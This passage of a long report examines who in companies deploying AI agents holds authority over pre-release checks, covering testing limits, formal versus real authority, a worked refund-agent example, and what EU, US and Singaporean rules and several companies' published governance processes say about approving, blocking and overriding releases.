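# Who has authority over release checks for AI agents in the companies that deploy them

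## What a release gate is and what authority over it consists of

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Most companies that use agents buy access to a model from a vendor, write instructions for it, connect it to their own systems and make it available to customers or staff. These are deploying companies. A release gate is the check an agent must pass before it goes live in one of them, when someone has to decide that it is safe enough. The person who makes that decision in practice may not be the one named in company policy.

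Ordinary software has had release gates for decades. Programmers run tests, a colleague reads the code, and a manager approves the release date. This routine works poorly for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent as a loop that reads its situation, reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Programming tasks often take more than forty steps, so a mistake near the start may surface only at the end. The model also samples its output, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Programmers can measure how much of an ordinary program their tests have exercised, but there is no accepted equivalent for agents. The paper lists the failure rates that teams tolerate among their "project-specific judgments". A gate for an agent therefore produces a failure rate, and a person has to decide what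 rate is acceptable.

### Which changes go through the gate

The first launch is the obvious occasion for a release check, but an agent keeps changing afterwards. A customer-service agent that could only read orders can cancel them once someone gives it a new tool. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) points out that the same language model can underlie a read-only assistant and an agent with authority to alter operational records, so evaluating the model alone is not enough to justify releasing either. A product manager can also change an agent's behaviour everywhere at once, without any new code, by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation.

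Two other events are easier to miss because nobody files a release request for them. The vendor may replace the model with a newer version, which changes the agent without any action by the deploying company. Or an employee in the finance department may build an agent from menus in an office program, with no engineering release to attach a gate to.

*AI-GRACE* is a proposed method for companies that deploy agents, so far applied only to a fictional bank. When an agent's model, data, tools, scale or authority changes, the company must reassess the parts affected. It can restrict or suspend an agent as a protective response, but it needs a new decision to expand what the agent may do. For example, when the fictional bank adds a new source of customers' bills, its staff must repeat the checks for malicious instructions hidden in a bill, but they can keep the evidence about payments if the payment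 route has not changed.

If a release gate covers too much, people may go around it, which is a reason not to send every edit through a committee. Kovrr's *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026), an essay by a firm that sells AI governance software, argues that if approval takes six weeks, teams build what they need anyway and describe it as a script. Kovrr offers no data for this, but it is plausible. Kovrr proposes sorting agents by whether they can do something irreversible and whether they reach data or decisions that affect people outside the company. An agent that does neither would get a light check within a day.

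### Four powers behind the word "owner"

Companies tend to give each agent an "owner". The word covers four powers, and one person seldom holds all of them except in a small firm.

The power to set the tests and thresholds comes first and gets the least attention. Whoever has it decides what counts as a failure, how many failures are acceptable and, by leaving tests out, which failures nobody looks for. Huo and colleagues report that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects deal with security, performance, privacy and similar qualities; the rest check whether the agent does its job. An insecure agent could pass a gate made of such tests without anyone having decided that its insecurity was acceptable.

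The engineers who built the agent usually run the tests. This work can influence the release decision even though it looks clerical, because the engineers pick the cases, see the raw failures, decide which of those came from faulty tests, and write the summary that everyone else reads.

Blocking a release means stopping it until someone lifts the stop, which is stronger than recording a concern while the release goes ahead. According to Kovrr, most companies can only record concerns but talk as if doing so could halt a release. That is a vendor's impression, but the distinction is sound and easy to apply by checking what happened to the release the day after the objection.

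Overriding means releasing despite a block or a failed test. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and everyone below holds decision rights informally. On that view, the chief executive can lift any reviewer's block unless a law or a regulator prevents it. A company may have good reason to release over an objection, and Kovrr objects only to overrides that leave no record. The usual record is a risk acceptance, a signed document in which a named person takes responsibility for a known, unfixed risk.

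Companies divide these powers among much the same people. The sponsor is the manager whose product or budget gains from the release, often the head of a product or a business unit. Engineering builds the agent and generally runs the tests. Security staff look for ways to attack it or make it leak data. Lawyers and privacy officers assess whether the company may deploy it at all, and a risk or compliance department keeps a list of what could go wrong. Some companies put these people together in an AI committee. The chief executive is senior to all of them but may hear of the agent only if two of them disagree. In this report, a reviewer is any person or committee that assesses the agent and does not answer to the sponsor for the result, which excludes, for example, a security engineer whose bonus depends on the sponsor's launch.

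There is disagreement about who should make the release decision. Kovrr would move it from security staff to whoever owns the process in which the agent works, because it argues that security cannot keep saying no to the business and prevail in the end. Security would report its findings, and the process owner would decide and be accountable for the outcome. This is attractive when one manager bears both the gains and the losses. But if the process owner is also the sponsor and the losses fall on another department, the decision goes to the person with the least reason to refuse.

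### The three lines

Large companies, especially banks, already have a scheme for dividing such work, the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) set out in 2020. The first line is the business itself, which delivers products and services and owns the risks of doing so. The second is the risk function, including compliance and information security, which supplies "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The third is internal audit, which answers to the board and reports on whether the other arrangements work.

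British regulators were already describing "three lines of defence" at financial firms in 2003, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by a seller of risk software. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page shows that the current version dates from July 8, 2026, when a new statement replaced the 2020 paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure, and Protecht finds no material difference between the two versions.

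A company can follow the scheme faithfully and still have nobody who can block an agent's release, so if it wants that power to exist, it has to add it. Internal audit keeps its independence by taking no management decisions, so it cannot hold the power to block, though it can examine whether the gate works and tell the board. The sponsor sits in the business line and owns the risk. The reviewer therefore fits best in the risk function, but the IIA's list of what a risk function does doesn't include a right to stop anything. According to the 2020 text, such functions are also "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. In Protecht's summary, the business makes decisions, the risk function makes them better, and audit gives assurance about how people reached them.

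Reporting lines affect how much authority a reviewer has. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in autumn 2025. In that survey, 72% said their organisation used the model to divide roles between risk and audit, though this probably overstates its use across all companies, since people in those professions work where such departments exist. Separate departments for enterprise-wide risk reported mainly to a chief risk officer (35%), the chief executive (20%) or the chief financial officer (11%), and only about 12% reported to the board or one of its committees. Most such reviewers therefore work under the same executives who want the product released. And 32% of respondents said that their head of audit also oversaw or had duties in some risk function, which weakens the one line that is supposed to be independent.

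### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who has been given the power to block a release may still not control the decision. The standard treatment of this distinction comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The two diverge because of differences in who has information.

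Their model has a superior and a subordinate (economists call them "principal" and "agent", a usage unrelated to AI agents). Several projects are open to them, and some are bad enough that neither would choose blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth; the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only he finds out, he recommends the one he prefers, and she accepts it because his interests partly match hers, so his advice is better than guessing or doing nothing. His preference therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide. As a hypothetical example, if a reviewer fully understands one release in five and the product team understands its agent nine times in ten, the team makes the real decision 72% of the time.

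How hard will she look? Let *B* be the value to her of her best project, *α* the fraction of that value she can expect when he chooses, and *g*(*E*) the cost of her effort. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

and it is greatest where (1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), that is, where a little more digging costs as much as it brings in. She digs more when the stakes are high and less when she trusts the subordinate or thinks him well informed. His own effort falls as hers rises, since there is little point in studying a question that someone else will settle. This second effect is the serious argument for leaving product teams alone. A reviewer who reopens every choice may end up with teams that no longer bother to find out how their agent fails.

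When the sponsor's team holds the test results, as it usually does at first, the model implies that the reviewer will mostly approve what the team proposes, and that this is sensible given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that weaken her control further. A superior with too many subordinates loses control of each, as a reviewer responsible for forty agents would. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior investigates a product less thoroughly before approval when its useful life is shorter. A fixed launch date would have the same effect. They also show that a subordinate who expects an informed superior to choose against him does better by withholding information that would help her investigate. A team's suspicion that its test cases were too easy is information of this kind.

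A footnote in the paper offers a solution that is about the best theoretical case for a gate. Suppose one of the possible projects would actually harm the superior, and suppose the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it as soon as she sees it. Then even a superior who knows nothing about the projects can refuse every proposal until the subordinate shows her that his is not the harmful one. This requires that refusal be the default and that she can check the evidence. Raw logs and tests that the reviewer can rerun would qualify, but a pass rate on a slide is "soft" information, which the reviewer can accept or reject but not verify.

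When several superiors with different aims share authority, their conflict may make a veto more likely and give each a reason to investigate for herself. In a more collegial body, Aghion and Tirole note, the subordinate may be able to play them off against one another. Either could happen in an AI committee of lawyers, engineers and product managers, and the committee's charter will not determine which.

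Kovrr proposes telling a real gate from a sham by checking whether it has ever refused anything. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overrulings needs correcting for self-censorship, because people do not put forward projects they expect to be rejected. A record with no refusals is equally consistent with a gate that would approve anything and one so respected that teams never submit weak agents. Telling them apart requires knowing what teams dropped or repaired beforehand.

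Organisation scholars use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between a company's stated policy and what its staff do, or between what they do and what it achieves. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, proposes to score the gap between documented and practised authority using decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured questioning, but has not yet tried the method on a company. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to AI that advises managers, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval. A model that grades an agent's test runs and drafts the release summary could gain authority in the same way, and the reviewer would then depend on the software as well as on the sponsor's team.

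### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. Each conversation ends in an $80 refund or a refusal. The retailer's policy allows wrongful refunds in at most 0.5% of conversations. The sponsor's team runs 1,000 test conversations, and the agent wrongly gives a refund in nine, or 0.9%.

Nine is more than five, so the agent seems to have failed. But 1,000 conversations are a sample, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%, with the threshold inside it. An agent whose true rate was exactly 0.5% would still produce nine or more failures in roughly 7% of such test runs. What the policy requires here depends on a detail that its author probably never considered:

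| Rule for the gate | Failures allowed in 1,000 tests | Result for nine failures |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate must not exceed 0.5% | 5 | Block |
| The whole interval must lie below 0.5% | 0 | Block |
| Block only if the whole interval lies above 0.5% | 10 | Release |

All three are defensible readings of "at most 0.5%", so someone must choose among them. The interval also depends on the test conversations resembling real ones, but real customers who discover a phrase that gets them money will use it again.

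At 20,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.9% means 180 wrongful refunds, which cost $14,400. At the threshold, the cost would be $8,000. Across the interval, it ranges from about $6,600 to $27,000. The sponsor runs customer service, and the agent saves that department's budget $60,000 a month in staff time, but the wrongful refunds come out of the store operations budget.

To the sponsor, release brings in $60,000 and costs nothing. The retailer as a whole gains $45,600, and would still be well ahead at the worst end of the interval, so on money alone the sponsor happens to be right. But the sponsor's figure would be the same at any error rate, so its enthusiasm is no evidence about that rate. The retailer starts losing money once wrongful refunds pass 3.75% of conversations. At 5% it would lose $20,000 a month, while customer service still showed its $60,000 gain. Aghion and Tirole give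 harm to other divisions as a reason why companies keep some decisions at the centre, and this is a small example. The sponsor's team also holds the nine transcripts, and it can truthfully tell the reviewer that the agent was right 99.1% of the time.

The reviewer can block the release and, by Kovrr's advice, can defend the block more easily by naming the missing evidence than by expressing unease. The reviewer could reasonably ask for another 1,000 tests. If the failure rate held, 18 failures in 2,000 tests would give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.4%, just clear of the threshold, which would settle the argument. If the extra tests took a week, the sponsor would lose about $14,000 in savings, so the sponsor will resist.

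A narrower release may get the same answer for less money. The agent could handle a tenth of the conversations for a month, provided that someone outside the sponsor's team checks the refunds and counts the wrongful ones. At the tested rate, those 2,000 real conversations would produce 18 wrongful refunds and a loss of $1,440. Alternatively, the agent could prepare every refund for a person to confirm. Cuneo and colleagues' fictional bank handles payments this way, with the customer giving the approval. Either way, any later expansion of the agent's remit would need a new decision at the gate.

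Someone above the reviewer can instead override the failed test by signing a risk acceptance. A useful risk acceptance would state the measured rate and its interval, the expected monthly loss and the department that pays it. It should be signed by the head of store operations, who bears the loss, or by an executive over both departments, because the sponsor alone would be accepting a loss that falls on someone else. The acceptance should expire after, say, 60 days, or sooner if wrongful refunds pass $16,000 in a month. Without an end date, it could still cover the agent a year later, after the agent's prompt, its tools and the vendor's model had all changed. A proper audit of one month of full traffic would estimate the true rate to within about 0.15 of a percentage point, so whoever decides on renewal will have far better evidence than nine failures.

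## What laws, standards and regulators say about who must decide

The retailer in the refund example set its own threshold and chose who could sign a risk acceptance, and a real retailer would have much the same freedom. Governments and standards bodies have published a good deal about AI since 2023, but little of it binds a company that buys a model and builds an agent on it, and hardly any of it specifies who in the company decides on release.

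The texts differ in whether they name a decision-maker, require independence from the sponsor, give anyone the power to block a release, and regulate overrides. They show what legislators and regulators require or recommend, which may differ widely from what companies do. IAPP, a professional body for people who work in privacy and AI governance, reports that teams tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight, though such a chart shows formal authority at best. IAPP does not give a count of how many teams do this.

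### Which companies the rules reach

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of the binding texts. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. Article 26 sets out deployers' duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. These are either used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, or built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the refund agent almost certainly is not.

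Whoever makes that classification controls whether the duties apply at all. IAPP warns that most teams have opinions about how to classify their systems, but few have a written policy or an approved decision. A sponsor with a launch date has a reason to prefer the classification that carries fewer duties.

These duties do not apply yet. Article 26 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. The wording of Article 26 did not change, but the Omnibus added it to the provisions on which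 the Commission must issue guidelines, which may specify more clearly who should hold authority.

The Act will cover a high-risk system that went into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The phrase "significant changes in their designs" does not make clear whether a new prompt, a new tool or a new version of the vendor's model counts. A company therefore has a reason to launch a hiring agent in November 2027 rather than January 2028, and then to treat each later edit as minor.

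A company that builds a hiring agent on a bought model and puts the agent into service under its own name is probably the agent's provider as well as its deployer. Providers must run a quality management system that includes a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The Act lets the company decide who in that framework approves a release.

Two prominent state laws in the United States do not cover most deploying companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought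 it close to California's law, also applies to frontier developers. A bank or retailer that only pays a vendor for access to a model has not trained one, so neither law covers it. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so it could cover a company that retrained a frontier model on an enormous scale, but few deploying companies do this.

Even the developers that SB 53 covers can choose who decides whether to deploy. The law requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments as part of that decision.

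The other American texts are narrower or voluntary. Bank regulators publish guidance on how banks should check their mathematical models. OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, but these don't bind companies. Any organisation can voluntarily adopt the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, or seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published the same year. A customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

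The text that best fits deploying companies is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched on January 22, 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds them or gets them from a third party. Compliance is voluntary, but the organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. IMDA issued an updated version on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

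### Naming the person who decides

The human oversight required by Article 26 of the EU AI Act takes place while a system is running. Deployers must assign it to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and must support them. Under Article 14, these people must be able to disregard a high-risk system's output or stop the system. A company could give a recruiter the power to reject the agent's ranking of a candidate and still leave the launch decision entirely to the sponsor. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they arrange the oversight.

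The Act requires some steps before launch, but none of them is a decision on whether to release. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. Article 26 does not require their consent, although national labour law may. Public bodies and some private companies, including those that use AI to score credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to an authority, but no result counts as a failure. The Omnibus lets deployers refer in this assessment to a privacy assessment they have already made. It also requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire, with an automated tool, and the sponsor's own staff could fill in the questionnaire.

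NIST's framework deals more directly with the release decision. Its item MANAGE 1.1 calls for determining whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether "its development or deployment should proceed". This describes a release gate but does not specify who decides. GOVERN 2, on accountability, partly fills that gap. It calls for the organisation to document roles and lines of communication, and for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. Under that wording, an executive can be responsible for a release that a product manager approved and the executive never saw.

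ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and make them known within the organisation. "Designated management" must also approve the plan for treating AI risks and the acceptance of any remaining risk. The company chooses whom to designate, and the clause does not rule out the sponsor.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists "making humans meaningfully accountable" as the second of four parts of Singapore's framework. The January version had senior leaders set the permitted uses of agents, product teams build and test them, security staff set safeguards, and users carry duties of their own. It also asked companies to set checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person's approval. Those approvals cover single actions, such as a large payment, so a company could have many of them without any particular person having approved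 the agent's release.

Some rules outside AI policy are more specific about who is responsible. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls every year.

### Independence and "effective challenge"

American bank regulators have given the fullest official account of what makes a reviewer effective. Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and an error in one can misprice thousands of loans. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

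A reviewer has the right incentives if approval brings no personal gain. SR 11-7 called for models to be validated by staff who were generally not responsible for developing or using them and had no stake in whether they passed. The letter's full guidance added that pay and company culture matter as well as separation from the developers. A reviewer in another department who shares in a launch bonus would still have the wrong incentives.

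Competence means knowing enough to find the faults, knowledge that the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model lacks. Under SR 11-7, developers and users could do part of the checking when they were the best people for it, but an independent party then had to review their work critically and carry out additional checks. For the refund agent, the engineers could run the 1,000 test conversations, but the reviewer would read the nine failures and write some new conversations instead of relying on the team's summary.

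Influence is the condition companies can most easily leave out, because an organisational chart does not show when it is missing. The full guidance traced it to explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from higher management. An independent expert whose memo nobody answers has not provided effective challenge. The letter suggests judging the quality of validation partly by "the actions taken to address issues" that reviewers identify. This is a better test of a gate than counting refusals, because it also counts agents that teams repaired after an objection.

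The three conditions can conflict. The people who understand an agent best are usually the ones who built it, and a reviewer who moves to a separate department becomes more independent but no longer works with the system every day. SR 11-7 lets developers do the testing and has someone else check their work, but this only works if the reviewer has time to do more than read it.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and restates its conditions as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The last condition is worded as strongly as before.

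The rest of SR 26-2 is looser, and the law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based. SR 26-2 drops the expectation that validators have no stake in the result. It says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure", and that clear accountability should cover conflicts of interest between reporting lines. There is a reasonable case for this, since a separate department can do careless work. But outsiders can check independence more easily than rigour, so the change leaves them with less to check.

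SR 26-2 is also aimed at fewer banks than the old guidance and is less strictly enforced. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC (2024) version of the old guidance generally excluded only FDIC-supervised banks with less than $1 billion. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and it withdraws the examiners' handbook booklet on the subject. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

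A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves a bank's own governance practices to guide its choice of controls. The 2011 definition of a model covered only methods with quantitative output and would have fitted a customer-service agent badly, so the exclusion changes less than it seems to. But under SR 11-7, even the more qualitative methods outside its scope were supposed to have "a rigorous control process", and the new footnote includes no such expectation. A bank can still choose to apply effective challenge to an agent, but the model-risk guidance does not call for it. In April the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) on July 9.

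Competence is harder to achieve when a company has bought the model. SR 11-7 applied validation equally to vendors' models. SR 26-2 notes that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods but still recommends that banks validate what they buy. Under the EU's Omnibus, when a company turns a bought system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this could give a reviewer some of the "hard" information that a pass rate lacks. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools to agree in writing on information and access. Much will therefore depend on the contract's terms.

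NIST recommends that regular assessments involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires an independent review by agency staff who had no direct part in development. Neither requires the reviewer to be independent of the system's sponsor, so a colleague in the product manager's own department who wrote none of the code could satisfy either. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal auditors to be impartial, but they examine the management system as a whole. Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets no independence requirement for deployers' reviewers.

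### The power to stop

Article 26's strongest requirement to stop using a system applies after release. If a deployer has reason to consider that a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the company as a whole, which can be fined for ignoring it. If a recruiter tells the sponsor that the hiring agent keeps rejecting older applicants, the sponsor may decide that this is a coincidence and see no reason to suspend use. Article 26 does not give the recruiter a right to suspend the agent, nor does it specify who may end a suspension.

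Under another paragraph of the same article, police who use a high-risk system to identify a suspect from recorded footage must normally get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must ask beforehand or within 48 hours. If refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The decision-maker is outside the police's chain of command, and the article gives no senior officer the power to overrule it. The rule covers each use of a system, not its launch, but it shows that the EU's legislators could write a binding block, and they wrote none for companies.

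Article 26 also forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. The ban depends only on registration, not on whether the system is safe.

NIST's framework asks organisations to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating AI systems that don't behave as intended, and says that development and deployment should stop if risks are unacceptable. It does not say who can insist on this if the sponsor disagrees. ISO/IEC 42001's reference controls include a process for reporting concerns about an AI system, but a report only records the concern and does not block the release. A company may also omit a control if it justifies doing so.

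The clearest grant of blocking power was in the old bank guidance, whose full 2011 text said that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. SR 26-2 refers to influence to effect change, which could include the power to block but doesn't have to. A bank that wants its reviewers to be able to stop an agent would have to write that power into its own policy, as any other deploying company would.

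### Releasing anyway

M-25-21 contains the fullest written procedure for overrides. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, but the memorandum allows waivers.

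Only the agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, may waive one or more practices for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency keeps a central record of its waivers, reports each one to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. The officer must confirm every year that a waiver is still valid and can revoke it at any time.

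This goes further than the risk acceptance in the refund example, because it limits the reasons for an override as well as recording it. The sponsor's wish to avoid a week of extra tests would not qualify under the first ground and would be hard to fit under the second. But the second ground is broad enough that a determined official can call many operations critical. The chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, is also responsible for promoting the agency's adoption of AI and so has some of a sponsor's motives. The report to OMB is therefore important, because someone outside the agency learns of each waiver and can ask about it.

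M-25-21 does not bind companies, but a company could copy most of its design. A named executive would decide for one system at a time, on a short list of permitted grounds. The board or its audit committee could replace OMB as the outside reader of those decisions.

Bank guidance has allowed exceptions too. Under the 2011 text, control staff could let a bank use a model temporarily before it was fully validated, with safeguards such as limits on its use and a deadline for finishing validation. Under SR 26-2, "an urgent business need" may justify early use. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant stakeholders about them, and consider controls such as limits or closer monitoring. SR 26-2 sets no deadline and does not name anyone who must approve the exception. It matters who judges the urgency, because sponsors tend to see their own launches as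 urgent.

ISO/IEC 42001's approval of remaining risk could serve as an override procedure if the designated manager is someone other than the sponsor. Article 26 contains no waiver, so a company cannot lawfully excuse itself from the duty to suspend. But the company owes that duty to the state, and Article 26 does not require an executive who approves a launch over a reviewer's objection to sign anything, give reasons or tell anyone.

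| Text | Whom it covers | Names a decision-maker? | Requires independence from the sponsor? | Gives anyone the power to block? | Regulates overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | For oversight in use, not for release | No | The company must suspend risky use, but no person inside it holds the power | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | Executives are responsible for risk decisions, but no one in particular decides on deployment | Only from front-line developers | No | No |
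| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation, voluntarily | "Designated management", for remaining risk | Only for internal auditors | No | In part: management must approve remaining risk |
| Singapore's agentic framework (January 2026 version) | Organisations deploying agents in Singapore, voluntarily | Groups of staff, not one person | No | Over an agent's single actions, not its release | No |
| SR 11-7 | Banks, until April 2026 | The bank assigns the roles | Yes: generally staff with no stake in the result | Yes: control staff could restrict use | Yes: temporary exceptions with safeguards |
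| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion, and not for agents | The bank assigns the roles | "Sufficient independence" | Not expressly: influence to effect change | Loosely: early use for urgent need |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies only | The chief AI officer, for waivers | Only from the system's developers | The agency must stop non-compliant use | Yes: written, reported and reviewed each year |
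| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Not for deploying companies | Not for deploying companies | Not for deploying companies | Not for deploying companies |

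## How named companies and hospitals describe their own release gates

The law leaves most deploying companies free to design their own release gates, and a few have described theirs in public. These accounts come from insiders, who know the arrangements well and have a reason to present them favourably. They are good evidence of a gate's design, such as which departments sit on a committee, what a team must hand in, and whether policy lets anyone refuse a release. But they are poor evidence of what happens when reviewers want to stop a product that a senior manager has already promised to customers. An account that reported a refusal, or a release over the reviewers' objections, would give some evidence of how such disputes end.

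### Six company case studies

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from IAPP and the governance software company Credo AI, includes case studies supplied by seven companies. Mastercard, TELUS, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Kroll and Randstad mainly use AI, IBM both uses AI and builds models, and Cohere develops models. Kroll sells advice on AI risk and BCG delivers AI systems to clients, so a favourable account of their own controls also helps their business.

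Mastercard's account has the clearest sequence of steps. A core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects from every department, concentrating on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. Potentially high-risk projects go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The council and the core team then advise departments on how to reduce the risks. Taken literally, this means they can record concerns but not block a project, although few product managers would ignore a council of senior leaders. The case study does not cover what happens if the two chairs disagree.

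At BCG, every project, internal or for a client, goes into a risk management tool before work starts. The tool gives consultants an initial assessment of the risks and the safeguards they will need. If the project goes ahead, specialists in engineering, security, data protection, law and compliance assess it and add safeguards, which the team must build in during development. The specialists can therefore set conditions on a project even if they cannot refuse it. A Responsible AI Council of senior executives provides "review and guidance" for all high-risk uses, which at BCG include systems that may involve children. The project's executive sponsor can follow the risks and safeguards in the tool as staff record them. This makes it hard for the sponsor to claim ignorance later, but it also allows the sponsor to raise objections before the reviewers have reached a conclusion.

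The Canadian telecoms company TELUS comes closest to promising a release gate. Any employee can join its Purple Team, which attacks AI tools to find weaknesses before the tools are released to all staff or to customers. According to the case study, this helps convince staff that tools "will not be released until proven safe". But the case study does not identify who decides that a tool has been proven safe. The hypothetical refund agent that failed nine of 1,000 tests would pass or fail this standard depending on who applied it.

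Kroll's working group covers AI risk and AI strategy. Its members include lawyers, data scientists, forensic experts, product teams and sales staff, so some of the people who gain from a release are in the group that assesses it. Randstad, a staffing company, runs its programme from the legal and data protection department. A steering committee makes the main decisions about AI use and reviews cross-border uses. A separate Data Ethics Advisory Board can take up ethical questions on its own initiative or at the committee's request. The board could offer a second opinion on a disputed release, but the case study doesn't describe it as a route of appeal, and the board's name suggests it only advises.

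IBM's release gate has more to cover because IBM develops AI as well as using it. Its Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology works to ensure that staff follow company policy when they develop and use AI systems, and an AI Ethics Board governs those policies. An IBM reviewer who doubts one of the company's own models can, at least in principle, ask the colleagues who trained it. TELUS hosts outside companies' models on its own platform and relies partly on agreements with the providers to protect its data. Its reviewers can control what goes into these models, but they depend on the vendors for information about how the models were made.

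None of these six case studies reports that reviewers refused a system or sent one back, that anyone overrode the reviewers, or that a team could appeal. The companies may still refuse systems without publishing the refusals, since doing so gains them little and may embarrass a product team or reveal an unannounced product. Readers can therefore judge only the design of each review process, and in most of the six the design doesn't clearly give anyone the power to block a release.

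### Duke Health's checkpoints

Hospitals tend to publish more detail. Duke Health, the hospital system of Duke University in North Carolina, reviews algorithms through Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, which it describes as a collaboration between the medical school and the health system. The ABCDS committee keeps a registry of algorithms and evaluates them from development or purchase through to use. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires registration of every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. The rule covers formulas that doctors have agreed on as well as machine learning, so a team must register such a tool even if it doesn't consider it AI.

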